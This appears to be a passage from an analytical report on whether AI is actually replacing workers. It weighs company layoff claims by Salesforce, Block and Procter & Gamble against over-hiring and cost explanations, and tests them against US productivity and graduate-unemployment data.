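Jassy had little to gain by admitting to excess layers, so his account of the October round is fairly believable. It is weaker evidence about the January round because he gave it beforehand. Beth Galetti, who runs Amazon's human resources, told staff in January that broad reductions every few months were "not our plan".

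### Salesforce

Salesforce sells software that companies use to manage their customers. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, has said that AI allowed it to cut thousands of customer support jobs, according to NewsNation. In September 2025 he said support staff had fallen from 9,000 to about 5,000, and credited Agentforce, the company's own AI product for answering customers' questions.

Salesforce's support posts fell by 4,000, but it may have dismissed fewer people than that. The company said it had moved hundreds of support staff to other work, such as sales, and no longer needed to fill support vacancies. If 500 people moved and 1,000 left voluntarily, for example, 2,500 would have lost their jobs, and a headline figure of 4,000 AI layoffs would be 1,500 too high.

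Salesforce was also hiring elsewhere. In December 2024, Benioff had announced plans to recruit 2,000 people to sell its AI products. Software may therefore have replaced people in one department while the company's total workforce fell by much less, or not at all.

Redeploying staff reduces the number of layoffs but doesn't contradict the claim that AI replaced their work. Benioff named the task and a system that was already in use, and the company stopped filling the posts, which is more evidence than most employers give. The claim is still open to doubt because Salesforce sells Agentforce and can use every support post it removes to advertise it. The company had also over-hired, as Benioff admitted in January 2023 when he cut about a tenth of the workforce. Some of the support posts could have been left over from that period, though Salesforce had had more than two years to remove them.

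### Block

Block, which owns the payment services Square and Cash App, announced on 26 February 2026 that it would cut its workforce from over 10,000 people to just under 6,000. Jack Dorsey, its chief executive, wrote in Block's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter* that "a significantly smaller team, using the tools we're building, can do more". He predicted that most companies would make similar changes within a year.

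Block was not short of money. Its gross profit (revenue minus the direct costs of providing its services) rose 17% to $10.36 billion in 2025.

The obvious rival explanation is over-hiring. Block had roughly 3,835 employees in 2019 and about 13,000 at its peak in 2023, according to Parameter, a financial news site. Late in 2023, Dorsey told staff that the company's growth had "far outpaced the growth of our business and revenue", as Fortune (2024) reported. Block cut about 1,000 jobs in January 2024 and 931 in March 2025, according to Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*. Three weeks before Block announced the February cut, Fortune (2026) reported that up to 10% of the workforce could lose their jobs during annual performance reviews. If the February cut included those jobs, as many as a quarter of the 4,000 were at risk before Dorsey attributed the cut to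 AI.

Dorsey conceded that Block "over-hired during COVID", partly by building separate organisations for Square and Cash App, but said he had corrected this in 2024. Amrita Ahuja, the finance chief, defended the AI explanation in an interview with Estrada (2026), *Block’s CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months*, by citing gross profit per employee. It was about $500,000 in 2019 and stayed roughly the same while the workforce grew to 13,000. It then rose to $750,000 in 2024 and $1 million in 2025, and Block's targets implied about $2 million in 2026.

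Gross profit per employee should fall when a company hires people it doesn't need, so the years when it stayed flat are reasonable evidence against the charge of bloat. They are also hard to reconcile with Dorsey's 2023 note.

The later rise is weaker evidence for AI. In the fourth quarter of 2025, Block's gross profit was $561 million higher than a year earlier, and $384 million of that, or 68%, came from the part of the business that includes consumer loans. A lender can double the size of its loans without doubling its staff, whatever software it uses. The 2026 target is weaker still, because the layoffs themselves account for most of the improvement. Block expected a gross profit of $12.2 billion:

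$12.2 billion ÷ 10,000 employees = $1.2 million

$12.2 billion ÷ 6,000 employees = $2.0 million

Block's evidence about its engineers is better. It began developing Goose, an AI agent that carries out office and programming tasks, in early 2024, long before the cut. In May 2026, Block's *Form 8-K* (2026) reported that each engineer was making over 2.5 times as many changes to its live software in mid-April as in January. Part of this could be an effect of the layoffs. If Block cut its engineers by 40% and the rest took over all their work, changes per engineer would rise to 1 ÷ 0.6 = 1.7 times the old level. But a rise to 2.5 times would mean that 60% of the engineers made 50% more changes in total:

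0.6 × 2.5 = 1.5

Engineers can inflate a count like this by splitting their work into smaller changes. But quality didn't seem to suffer. In the first quarter, the rate of incidents after a change was over 70% lower than a year earlier, which Block credited to both AI and its wider work on reliability. Another tool, Builderbot, was making 15% of the changes almost by itself, with a person only approving the release.

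These numbers make it likely that AI had taken over some programming work, but they don't cover the compliance officers, marketers and support staff a payments company also employs.

Ahuja's account suggests that Block cut jobs in anticipation of what AI would be able to do. She acknowledged that the remaining employees would have to take on more work in the near term, which would be unnecessary if software were already doing all the work of the laid-off staff. She and Dorsey had considered a series of smaller cuts, but preferred a single one based on where they believed the world was heading. Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) reports that Block described the move as a bet on AI. Ahuja insisted that it was "not an overnight decision", but Fortune (2026) reported on a woman who had joined Block to build AI and lost her job weeks later.

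Block's shares closed at $54.53 before the announcement and reached nearly $69 in after-hours trading, according to Kurtenbach (2026), in *Jack Dorsey lays off 40% of Block*. That rise of about 26% is far above the average reaction of roughly zero that Ma's team found. But Block published strong quarterly results and a higher profit forecast at the same time, so nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to the layoffs, let alone to the AI explanation for them.

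Block made an operating loss of $172 million in the first quarter of 2026, but its gross profit in the third quarter was 22% higher than a year earlier. Adjusted operating income, which leaves out restructuring and some other costs, rose by 92%. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributes that rise almost entirely to Cash App's lending. Block could clearly grow with far fewer people, but we would expect that whether AI had replaced them or Block had never needed them.

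In November 2026, Block cut more jobs, in customer operations, risk operations and training content. Dorsey had argued in February for a single large cut because repeated rounds destroy morale. Baller Alert, citing Business Insider, says the message to staff mentioned "using better tools to handle routine tasks" but not AI. That wording sounds more like AI replacing workers than the February announcement did, yet a count based on employers' stated reasons could easily leave these cuts out of the AI total.

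A budget shift toward AI may also have played a part. *Tech companies are overhauling company structures to justify AI spending* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports Ahuja's October 2026 prediction that displacement would be among the workforce changes companies need to justify their AI spending. Block expects the February cut to save $800 million to $900 million a year. Testing this explanation would require comparing those savings with Block's spending on AI.

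### Procter & Gamble

On 19 November 2026, Procter & Gamble's head of product supply, Luc Reynaert, told investors about its plan to cut 20% to 30% of its manufacturing and logistics jobs by 2030, including contractors. In an earlier filing, the company had put the number of employees in these areas at 52,000, spread over 35 countries, according to trend's *Procter & Gamble will bis 2030 durch Jobabbau 10 Mrd. sparen* (2026). Leaving contractors aside, the plan therefore covers:

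20% × 52,000 = 10,400 jobs

30% × 52,000 = 15,600 jobs

The higher figure is very close to the 15,790 cuts that Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded for all of Ohio that month. Challenger seems to have counted the top of the worldwide range as one month's cuts by a US employer.

The plan is only loosely connected with AI. Human Resources Director listed AI among its reasons, but Morningstar's *P&G to Cut Up to 30% of Product-Supply Workers Amid Automation Push* (2026) mentions only automation, which may not involve AI if, for example, a machine is stacking boxes on pallets. Reynaert presented the cuts as part of Supply 3.0, a programme several years old that covers steadier supplies, digital systems and staff training.

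Costs are a strong rival explanation. Eastmoney's *宝洁计划到2030年削减最多30%制造和物流员工* (2026) attributes Procter & Gamble's plan to growing price pressure and reports that the company expected to pay $1.4 billion more for raw materials in its current financial year. The company wants up to $10 billion in productivity savings over four financial years, according to Business Quarter's *P&G targets major manufacturing workforce reductions* (2026). Weak demand does not explain the plan, since sales grew by 4% in the quarter to September, excluding acquisitions and currency movements.

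The plan might not require many dismissals. If 5% of product-supply workers leave each year and the company doesn't replace them, the workforce will shrink over four years by:

1 − 0.95⁴ = 19%

That almost reaches the lower target. The plan is an anticipatory cut because the company is forecasting what its machines will be able to do by 2030. The company could abandon the target, meet it by moving work to suppliers, or meet it with equipment it would have bought anyway.

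### How an outsider could tell replacement from relabelling

A useful announcement would list the tasks that software has taken over, such as settling windscreen claims under $1,000, and give the date the company began using the system. Any layoffs before that date were at best made in the expectation that the software would take over the work.

Checking whether a company kept up its output after cutting staff can rule out some explanations, such as a fall in orders, but it can't show whether AI replaced the workers or the company had hired too many. Suppose an insurer's 100 clerks settle 10,000 claims a month, and it dismisses 40 of them. If the other 60 still settle 10,000, AI may be doing the work of the 40, or 60 clerks may have been enough all along.

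| | Claims settled by clerks | Claims settled by software | Claims per clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the layoffs | 10,000 | 0 | 100 |
| After, if software replaced the 40 | 6,000 | 4,000 | 100 |
| After, if the insurer had too many clerks | 10,000 | 0 | 167 |

The insurer settles 10,000 claims in both cases, so its sales and profits would look the same. To tell whether clerks or software settle them, an outsider would need the number of claims that software settles without help. The outsider would also need data on complaints and corrected errors, because software can settle claims quickly but wrongly. In practice, some cases will be a mix of the two. If AI helps each clerk work faster, claims per clerk will rise for a reason unrelated to over-hiring, and the outsider would have to compare clerks who have the tool with clerks who don't.

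Which departments lose staff is another clue. If the insurer dismisses claims clerks and keeps its lawyers and sales staff, the software is a believable cause. If every department loses the same share of its staff, the insurer probably started with a savings target. If the insurer were moving money from payroll to AI, its AI spending would rise while the remaining clerks kept using the same tools.

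Finally, the posts should stay empty for a year or two. Outsiders would also have to count contractors, overseas offices and new job titles, since an insurer can dismiss forty clerks and pay an agency for forty more. Among the five companies, Klarna's plan to bring people back is the clearest warning that cuts may not last. Salesforce could settle much of the doubt about its claim by publishing how many support cases Agentforce closes alone and how many each remaining employee handles. Block could do so by listing its February cuts by department. Procter & Gamble still has time to publish each factory's output and staffing before its cuts begin, which would give outsiders a baseline for checking its plan in 2030.

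## What productivity figures can and cannot show about job replacement

Few companies publish enough information for outsiders to tell whether software took over the work of dismissed staff. Oxford Economics looked at labour productivity, which doesn't depend on companies' explanations. If AI does the work of people who have left, the economy produces as much as before with fewer hours of human work, so labour productivity rises. Oxford Economics reported in its public summary that productivity growth generally wasn't accelerating.

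Productivity figures are useful for ruling out mass replacement, but they are far too coarse to check the figure of one in twenty. US productivity has grown faster than it did in the 2010s. But growth slowed in 2025, when employers began blaming AI for large numbers of job cuts, and had returned to its long-run average by late 2026.

### How the test works

Because labour productivity is output per hour, for small changes:

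productivity growth ≈ output growth − growth in hours

The official US productivity measure covers nonfarm businesses, which produce about 76% of GDP, and excludes government and non-profit bodies. According to the first estimate for the third quarter of 2025, these businesses' output grew at an annual rate of 5.4% and their hours worked at 0.5%, so productivity grew at 4.9%.

When the insurer in the earlier example settles as many claims with 60 clerks as it did with 100, its output per hour of human work rises by two-thirds. The test still works if the 40 dismissed clerks find other jobs. National hours then recover, but the clerks' new work adds to output too. The gain is smaller if they produce less per hour in their new jobs.

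Productivity would have risen by the same amount if the insurer had employed 40 clerks too many, so faster productivity growth does not prove that AI is replacing people. Oxford Economics applied this reasoning to the burst of US productivity growth after the pandemic. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, it thought the growth probably came from companies making better use of "hoarded" labour, meaning people they had kept on with too little to do.

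Slow productivity growth is evidence against a very large correction of over-hiring as well as against mass replacement by AI. Oxford Economics applied this test only to AI, although over-hiring was one of its own explanations for the layoffs. Weak demand fits slow productivity growth best, because output then falls along with hours worked.

### How many replaced workers would show up

If AI had really replaced every worker whose job employers said they were cutting because of AI in 2025, and output had stayed the same, productivity across the country's 160 million payroll jobs would have risen by:

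54,836 ÷ 160 million = 0.03%

Counting only jobs in businesses would raise this slightly. If there were a fifth fewer of them, the result would be 0.04%.

The job cuts that employers attributed to AI in 2025 were too few to have a visible effect on productivity figures. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that productivity grew at an annual rate of 2.8% in the last quarter of 2025, then lowered this to 1.6%. That revision reduced the estimated level of productivity by about 0.3%, almost nine times the effect of all the year's AI-attributed cuts. The figures would therefore look the same whether all employers had told the truth about AI or none had. The 142,393 AI-attributed cuts in the first eleven months of 2026 would raise productivity by only 0.09%.

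Raising productivity by half a percentage point would take far more:

160 million × 0.5% = 800,000 jobs

Even that could be hard to notice in a single year, because productivity growth varies so much. It was −1.5% in 2022, 2.0% in 2023 and 3.0% in 2024, according to the March edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The effect would be easier to notice if AI replaced another 800,000 people every year for several years.

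Productivity figures are much more useful for testing claims that AI replaced larger numbers of workers. If AI had replaced 4 million American workers during 2025, that alone would have raised productivity by 2.5%, more than it grew that year. Other factors combined would have had to lower productivity.

Between these extremes, AI could replace many workers without a clear effect on productivity figures. Most private-sector economists expect generative AI to add 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points a year to US productivity growth over the next decade, according to BMO, a Canadian bank. If the higher figure came entirely from replacing people, it would mean 480,000 jobs lost a year. In practice, much of the gain would come from people getting more done in their existing jobs. But even this small gain is consistent with several times as many job losses as employers have attributed to AI.

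The test also applies to layoffs that companies never announce. If AI had accounted for 4.5% of all layoffs in 2025, the same as its share of announced cuts, replacing those workers, about 950,000 people, would have raised productivity by 0.6%. Productivity growth slowed that year, which makes such a large effect less likely but doesn't rule it out, because something else could have been holding productivity back.

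### The figures Oxford Economics had, and the ones it missed by a day

According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the brief described productivity growth since the release of generative AI as "weak and volatile" in the United States, Japan, the Eurozone and the United Kingdom. Lichtenberg reports that the brief also attributed a recent slowdown in that growth to the business cycle.

The latest official US productivity figures available on 7 January 2026 were for the second quarter of 2025. Productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.3% in that quarter and was 1.5% higher than a year earlier. Growth in 2024 was estimated at the time to be 2.8%, so Oxford Economics was right that productivity growth had slowed.

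US productivity growth was less obviously "weak". It had averaged 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019, so even the slower pace of mid-2025 was normal by recent standards. Before 2025, Oxford Economics' own lead US economist, Nancy Vanden Houten, had described productivity growth as above the average for the business cycle, RTTNews reported. She expected it to slow as the job market loosened but to continue "at a solid pace".

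The next morning, the government published its third-quarter productivity figures, which the shutdown had delayed. The January edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put growth at 4.9% and raised the second-quarter figure from 3.3% to 4.1%. Economists polled by Reuters had expected third-quarter growth of 3.0%, and 4.9% was the fastest pace in two years, according to The Standard's *US third quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years*.

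The 4.9% figure came out just after the brief had argued that productivity wasn't accelerating, but it is an annualized rate. Productivity rose about 1.2% in three months, and annualizing makes both that rise and any measurement error about four times as large. Compared with a year earlier, productivity was up only 1.9%, which was faster than the previous quarter's 1.5% but well below the growth of 2024.

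### US productivity up to the autumn of 2026

The table shows how much the estimates have changed. Those for 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 come from the August edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) and earlier editions. The most recent come from Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), which reports the November release.

| Quarter | Earlier estimate, annual rate | Later estimate, annual rate | Growth on a year earlier |
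|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, first | — | −0.9% | 2.0% |
| 2025, second | 3.3% | 4.2% | 2.1% |
| 2025, third | 4.9% | 5.2% | 2.5% |
| 2025, fourth | 2.8% | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| 2026, first | 0.3% | 0.8% | 2.9% |
| 2026, second | 1.4% | 2.1% | 2.2% (before the revision) |
| 2026, third | 3.6% | — | 2.1% |

Year-on-year productivity growth in the United States rose from 2.0% to 2.9%, then fell back to 2.1%. Growth for 2025 as a whole was also 2.1%, down from 3.0% in 2024. "Generally, it isn't" was therefore a fair answer to the question of whether US productivity growth was still picking up. "Volatile" was also a fair description, but "weak" was not, because growth in 2025 matched the average since 1947.

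The latest productivity growth figure, 3.6% for the third quarter of 2026, may be revised upward. It came out a week after the government's first estimate of GDP growth for that quarter, which *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) gives as 3.4%. Three weeks later, as Brown reported, a new estimate put GDP growth at 4.3%. If the estimate of business output growth rises by the same 0.9 points and the estimate of hours doesn't change, productivity growth for the quarter becomes about 4.5%. That would be another striking figure, but it would be just as unsafe to read on its own as the earlier one in January.

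Hours worked also show no sign of mass replacement. They grew by 0.4% in 2025 and at an annual rate of 0.1% in the third quarter of 2026. This slow growth could mean that AI is reducing the need for workers, or that fewer workers are available to hire.

The best official evidence that productivity growth has accelerated comes from corporations outside finance, a group that includes Amazon, Salesforce and Procter & Gamble. Their year-over-year productivity growth rose from 1.7% in the first quarter of 2025 to 3.7% in the first quarter of 2026. In the year to the first quarter of 2026, their output grew by 4.3% and their hours by 0.5%, so they produced more without cutting total hours. But this series is prone to large revisions. In January 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimate of these corporations' productivity growth for 2024 from 4.3% to 2.6%, a change almost as large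 as the acceleration.

### Erik Brynjolfsson's case that AI gains are visible

In February 2026, Erik Brynjolfsson, director of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, argued in the Financial Times that AI's effect on productivity had become visible. The government had just lowered its estimate of 2025 job growth by about 403,000, while GDP had kept growing, at 3.7% in the fourth quarter. *The AI-productivity pay off is here and it’s slightly terrifying* (Carrigan, 2026) quotes him as writing that producing as much with fewer workers "is the hallmark of productivity growth". He estimated that productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, and Slashdot's *Where's The Evidence That AI Increases Productivity?* quotes his comparison with an average of 1.4% a year over the past decade.

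He was right about the job counts. In March, the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised hours worked down for every quarter from the spring of 2024 to the autumn of 2025 and left output unchanged, which raised productivity. The size of the effect is roughly:

403,000 ÷ 160 million = 0.25%

However, a corrected count tells us only that people had been producing more per hour than statisticians thought. It doesn't tell us why.

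Revisions eventually lowered fourth-quarter GDP growth to 0.2%. Official productivity growth for 2025 was 2.1% when comparing annual averages, or 2.5% when comparing fourth quarters. Those rates are 0.6 and 1.0 percentage points above the 2007 to 2019 average of 1.5%. Brynjolfsson was right that productivity had been growing faster than in the 2010s, but the increase was smaller than a near doubling.

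The size of the acceleration also depends heavily on the starting date. These three averages all use the data published on 8 January 2026:

| Starting point | Average growth a year to the third quarter of 2025 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2019 | 2.0% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Start of 2021 | 1.3% | The Productivity Institute |
| Start of 2023 | 2.7% | Haver Analytics |

The Productivity Institute, a British research body, measures growth over a period that includes the 2022 decline in productivity. Batten's note for Haver Analytics, *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, starts just after that decline, when growth began to accelerate. This was also just after the release of ChatGPT, but the timing alone does not show that AI caused the acceleration. Productivity was already growing by 2.0% in 2023, when few companies had done more than try the technology, and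 it can rebound from a bad year without new technology.

### Other reasons for faster productivity growth

Companies may still have been cutting surplus staff left over from the pandemic. In *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, CSIS, a Washington think tank, compares the years up to 2025 with 2013 to 2019. Annual growth in labour slowed by about 1.3 percentage points, while output grew almost as fast as before. Either new technology or cuts to surplus hours could produce this pattern. CSIS also found that growth in capital (buildings, machines and software) had slowed, which it considers hard to reconcile with a technological explanation. One would expect companies that replace people with machines to add machines faster.

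Economists separate the effect of equipment from everything else with a formula:

growth in output per hour = growth in total factor productivity + capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour

Total factor productivity is output per combined unit of labour and capital, so it rises when a company gets more out of the same people and equipment. US workers receive about 53% of business output in pay and benefits, which leaves about 47% for capital. A 2% rise in capital per hour worked therefore raises output per hour by about 0.9%, even if nobody has found a better way of working.

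The economist Ernie Tedeschi found that total factor productivity had changed little while output per hour rose, according to Axios' *Productivity is booming* (2026). He attributed the extra output to companies using what they already owned more intensively, for example by running factories for longer and filling more hotel rooms. A hotel that serves more guests with the same receptionists has higher output per hour, even without new software. Tedeschi's examples also include busier server racks and AI chips, so demand for AI may explain part of the rise, but a data centre can sell more computing time without replacing any workers.

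Tedeschi also compared industries, which is a more sensitive version of the test. In an industry of 3 million people, replacing 51,000 of them would raise productivity by 1.7%, enough to stand out if it happened in one year. He found that productivity grew faster in the industries that use AI most. Their lead began before the pandemic, so AI can't have created it, though it may have added to it since then.

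Company spending on AI could also raise measured productivity, because building a data centre counts as output. Harvard economist Jason Furman estimated that data centres and related investment accounted for about 90% of US GDP growth in the first half of 2025, according to *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an Economist article in The Nightly. The boom continued into 2026. Rainey reports that investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter.

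This spending can be misleading because much of the equipment comes from abroad. If an American company buys a $30,000 chip from Taiwan, investment rises by $30,000, but so do imports. Statisticians subtract imports from GDP, so the purchase adds nothing to American output. An estimate of AI's share of growth that ignores imports will therefore be too high.

The same article cites research from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that found almost no underlying productivity growth after removing the effect of this investment. This finding supports Oxford Economics more strongly than the headline figures do. Mary Daly, the bank's president, was more guarded in *The AI Moment?* (Daly, February 2026). She called AI's effect on productivity "uncertain" and wanted to look for early signs of it in businesses as well as in the data.

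Productivity can also rise because the mix of workers changes. Suppose 90 people each produce $100 an hour and 10 building labourers each produce $50. The average is $95. If five of the labourers leave the country, the average rises by 2.5% to about $97.40, though nobody works any better. The Nightly mentions tighter immigration policy, which has removed workers from farming and construction, and a sharp fall in temporary jobs. The official figures exclude farms, so the immigration argument applies to them only through construction.

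No one has shown how much each of these causes contributed. Together they could easily account for the 0.6 to 1.0 percentage points by which growth in 2025 exceeded the earlier average. AI could be responsible for a few tenths of a point without anyone being able to prove it.

### Why new technology can take years to raise productivity

In 1987, the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." According to Rogelberg (2026), US productivity growth had dropped from 2.9% a year between 1948 and 1973 to 1.1% afterwards, even though companies had been buying computers for years. Economists call this Solow's paradox. Growth picked up in the late 1990s. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, adapted Solow's remark in Fortune (2026), writing that AI is everywhere "except in the incoming macroeconomic data".

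Syverson (2026) thinks AI is plausibly a general purpose technology, one with uses in almost every kind of production, like electricity or the internal combustion engine. Earlier technologies of this kind sped up productivity growth. But as the brief noted, companies usually have to reorganise their work first to remove bottlenecks.

For example, an insurance claim might go from a clerk who reads the form to an inspector who looks at the damaged car to a manager who approves the payment. The inspectors can inspect 500 cars a week. If AI lets the clerks read forms twice as fast, the insurer still settles only 500 claims a week, and the forms pile up on the inspectors' desks. To benefit, the insurer must cut the clerks' hours, train some of them as inspectors, or let customers send photographs of simple damage. Each of these takes planning, and the last may need new rules on fraud.

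Savings also shrink as they spread across an economy. Suppose AI saves 20% of the time on tasks that make up a quarter of a typical job, and a fifth of workers use it for them. The total saving is:

20% × 25% × 20% = 1%

If companies take five years to reach that point, AI adds about 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth, in the middle of BMO's range. A gain that small may not be detectable in national statistics, even though a worker who finishes those tasks in four-fifths of the time will notice the difference every day.

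Some of the time AI saves is lost because other people use AI too, as in the brief's example of hiring. If each vacancy attracts three times as many applications and recruiters read each one in a third of the time, they work as long as before to fill each post.

Companies also spend time preparing for AI, and this can hide gains they have already made. If software takes over the work of five clerks at our insurer, but the insurer needs five other people to clean up its records and test the system, it settles the same number of claims in the same number of hours, so its productivity hasn't changed even though AI has replaced five clerks. When the preparation is finished, productivity jumps. Economists call this pattern a J-curve, because measured productivity can dip before it climbs. Brynjolfsson believes the United States has passed the bottom of the curve and entered a "harvest phase".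 Slok was unsure whether AI has a J-curve.

Bottlenecks support Oxford Economics' view that AI isn't yet replacing many workers, because a company that hasn't reorganised its work usually can't replace many people. The J-curve weakens that view, because companies whose productivity looks flat may already have replaced workers. But productivity figures could miss millions of replaced workers only if companies needed nearly as many people to prepare for AI. Both delays make slow productivity growth a poor guide to the next few years, just as the statistics in 1987 gave little indication that growth would speed up in the late 1990s.

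Oxford Economics' *US AI tracker* (2026), published on 27 May, described AI's effect on overall productivity as "mostly muted" and attributed this to how little companies were using it. More than two-thirds of the firms that had adopted AI used it for just a few business functions, most often sales and marketing, strategy, and IT. Oxford Economics had not changed its conclusion, but it now considered the depth of use within companies the most important thing to watch.

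The tracker did find a visible effect in the information sector, which includes software and media companies and leads in adopting AI. Hiring and layoffs there had both increased, while total employment had barely changed. A software company that dismisses 50 testers and hires 50 AI engineers would fit this pattern. Its total hours would stay the same, so the productivity test would detect the change only if its output also rose.

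## Graduate unemployment and the growing supply of graduates

If AI is reducing the need for office workers, new graduates may feel it first, because a company can stop recruiting juniors without laying anyone off. Unemployment among recent American graduates rose after ChatGPT's release. In the brief, Oxford Economics attributed the rise to weaker job markets and a growing supply of graduates, though many people had concluded that AI was taking entry-level jobs.

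The brief was probably right that AI was not the main cause of the rise in graduate unemployment. Its description of the rise as cyclical is less convincing, because graduates' position in the job market had been weakening for two decades and Oxford Economics itself had called the problem structural in May 2025.

### How high graduate unemployment went

According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the brief put unemployment among recent US graduates at 3.9% in November 2022, 5.5% at its peak in March 2025 and 4.9% in August 2025. This rate usually comes from a New York Fed series based on a monthly government survey of households. Poleg explains in *Graduate unemployment* that the series covers people aged 22 to 27 who have at least a bachelor's degree and are not enrolled in school.

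The table also includes a figure for September 2024 from Sherwood News' *Getting a college degree doesn’t guarantee a good job*, two from a New York Fed media advisory (2026), and the latest from *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026), a local news report from New York State.

| Period | Unemployment among recent graduates |
|---|---|
| March 2019 | 3.6% |
| November 2022 | 3.9% |
| September 2024 | 5.3% |
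| March 2025 | 5.5% |
| August 2025 | 4.9% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 5.3% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 5.7% |
| March 2026 | 5.6% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 5.2% |

Most of the rise in graduate unemployment came before the end of 2024, well before employers began blaming AI for large numbers of layoffs. AI could still have contributed, since companies can stop hiring long before they dismiss anyone.

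Oxford Economics thought the fall in graduate unemployment after its March 2025 peak was hard to reconcile with a steadily worsening AI shock. But by the end of 2025 the rate had risen above that peak, so this argument was out of date when the brief appeared. The New York Fed hadn't yet published the end-of-2025 figure at that point.

It was a weak argument anyway, because the series is noisy. Recent graduates make up only about 5% of the labour force, so the survey reaches few of them. If it reached 3,000 in a month and 5% were unemployed, the typical sampling error would be:

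√(5% × 95% ÷ 3,000) = 0.4 percentage points

Averaging three months of data, as the New York Fed does, reduces the error but doesn't remove it, so a rise or fall of half a point over a few months is weak evidence about AI's effect.

A better test came in the summer of 2026, when far more companies were using AI. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) studied people aged 22 to 25 whose highest qualification was a bachelor's degree. They compared that summer with earlier ones because unemployment among young graduates is nearly two percentage points higher from June to August than in the rest of the year. Their unemployment rate did not spike, and it did not rise significantly compared with the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees.

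Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking, whom the official rate omits. This raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was again no significant increase in 2026. The data could be too noisy to show a small effect, but the results make a sudden collapse in graduate hiring that summer unlikely.

### Whether slowdowns hit graduates hardest

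The brief argued that graduate unemployment usually rises more sharply than total unemployment in a US downturn, so the latest rise was normal. The worst recent downturn doesn't fit that claim well. Olson (2026), in *New U.S. college grads now have higher unemployment than the average worker*, reports that about 7% of recent graduates were unemployed in mid-2010, after the financial crisis, compared with almost 10% of all workers. That was the largest gap in graduates' favor since the series began in 1990. Builders and manufacturers, who employ many people without degrees, had made some of the deepest job cuts.

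The brief's claim could still be true of proportional increases. If graduate unemployment rises from 2% to 4% while total unemployment rises from 5% to 9%, the graduate rate has risen by a larger proportion (100% against 80%) but by fewer percentage points (two against four).

The claim may also rest on a confusion between being young and having a degree. Young people suffer more in downturns because employers become less willing to hire anyone without experience. But young people with degrees usually do better than those without, as Ember (2026) points out in *Young Graduates Face the Grimmest Job Market in Years*. In early 2026 the unemployment rate was 5.6% for recent graduates and 4.2% for all workers. Olson calls this gap the widest on record, and it opened without a recession.

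A cyclical explanation can survive this if the slowdown was of an unusual kind. In 2008 and 2009, employers dismissed people in large numbers. In 2025 they kept the staff they had and hired few new ones, which protects a 45-year-old accountant and hurts a 22-year-old who wants to become one. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* blames this low hiring for much of young graduates' difficulty and finds it across industries, including those that employ few of them. The information sector, where one might expect AI to do most damage, employs only 2.3% of young graduates. Even if a quarter of those had lost their jobs and found nothing else, graduate unemployment would have risen by only:

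2.3% × 25% = 0.6 percentage points

The rise to March 2025 was 1.6 points. General caution among employers more easily explains the breadth of the slowdown than a technology that some industries had barely begun to use does. Still, AI could also have reduced hiring in other industries, and an economy-wide hiring freeze would itself need a cause.

### Canada and the United States against Japan and South Korea

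The brief also found that between the third quarters of 2022 and 2025, graduate unemployment rose most in countries where total unemployment rose most, such as Canada and the United States. It rose much less in Japan and South Korea, where job markets stayed strong. In spring 2026, unemployment was still below 3% in Japan and South Korea, according to the OECD's *Unemployment rates* (2026). In March it was 6.7% in Canada and 4.3% in the United States, according to the OECD's *Labour market situation* (2026).

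Unemployed graduates are also counted in total unemployment, but they are too few to make the comparison meaningfully circular. With graduates at 5% of the labour force, a rise of 1.6 points in their unemployment rate adds only 0.08 points to the national rate.

A bigger problem is that countries differ in many ways at once. If American and Canadian companies also adopted AI faster than Japanese ones, an AI explanation would predict the same ranking. The comparison can separate the two explanations only if it includes countries where AI spread quickly but the job market stayed strong, or the reverse.

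In Canada, vacancies for jobs that required a bachelor's degree and less than three years' experience fell by more than half between 2022 and 2025, according to The Conversation's *Canada is producing more graduates than ever* (2026). Either a hiring slump or AI could have caused that drop. A record increase in temporary residents in 2023 also enlarged Canada's young working-age population, which may explain some of the rise in youth unemployment there.

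The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries, compared unemployment among graduates in their twenties with unemployment in the whole working-age population in Australia, Canada, the European Union and the United States. The gap had been widening in all four since before the pandemic. The OECD dated intensive business use of language models (the technology behind ChatGPT) to between mid-2023 and early 2024, based on how fast companies were recruiting people with AI skills. The gap did not start widening faster in any of the four around that time.

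The OECD concluded that AI was unlikely to be the main cause. Its four-quarter averages would blur a sudden change, and recruitment of AI specialists is only a rough guide to how many companies use AI. But the trend began before the pandemic, so ChatGPT can't have started it. It also doesn't look purely cyclical, because it continued through years when employers were very short of staff. The OECD thinks weak job markets contributed, along with long-term changes such as companies moving office work abroad and caring less about formal qualifications.

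### A decline that began around 2000

The long-term change is clearest in how quickly graduates find work. In the Cleveland Fed study *Are Young College Graduates Losing Their Edge in the Job Market?*, Cline and Kaymak (2025) split unemployment among 22- to 27-year-olds into two flows. The entry rate is the number of people who become unemployed in a month divided by the number with jobs. The exit rate is the share of unemployed people who leave unemployment, usually by finding work.

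Unemployment settles at the level where the two flows are equal:

unemployment rate = entry rate ÷ (entry rate + exit rate)

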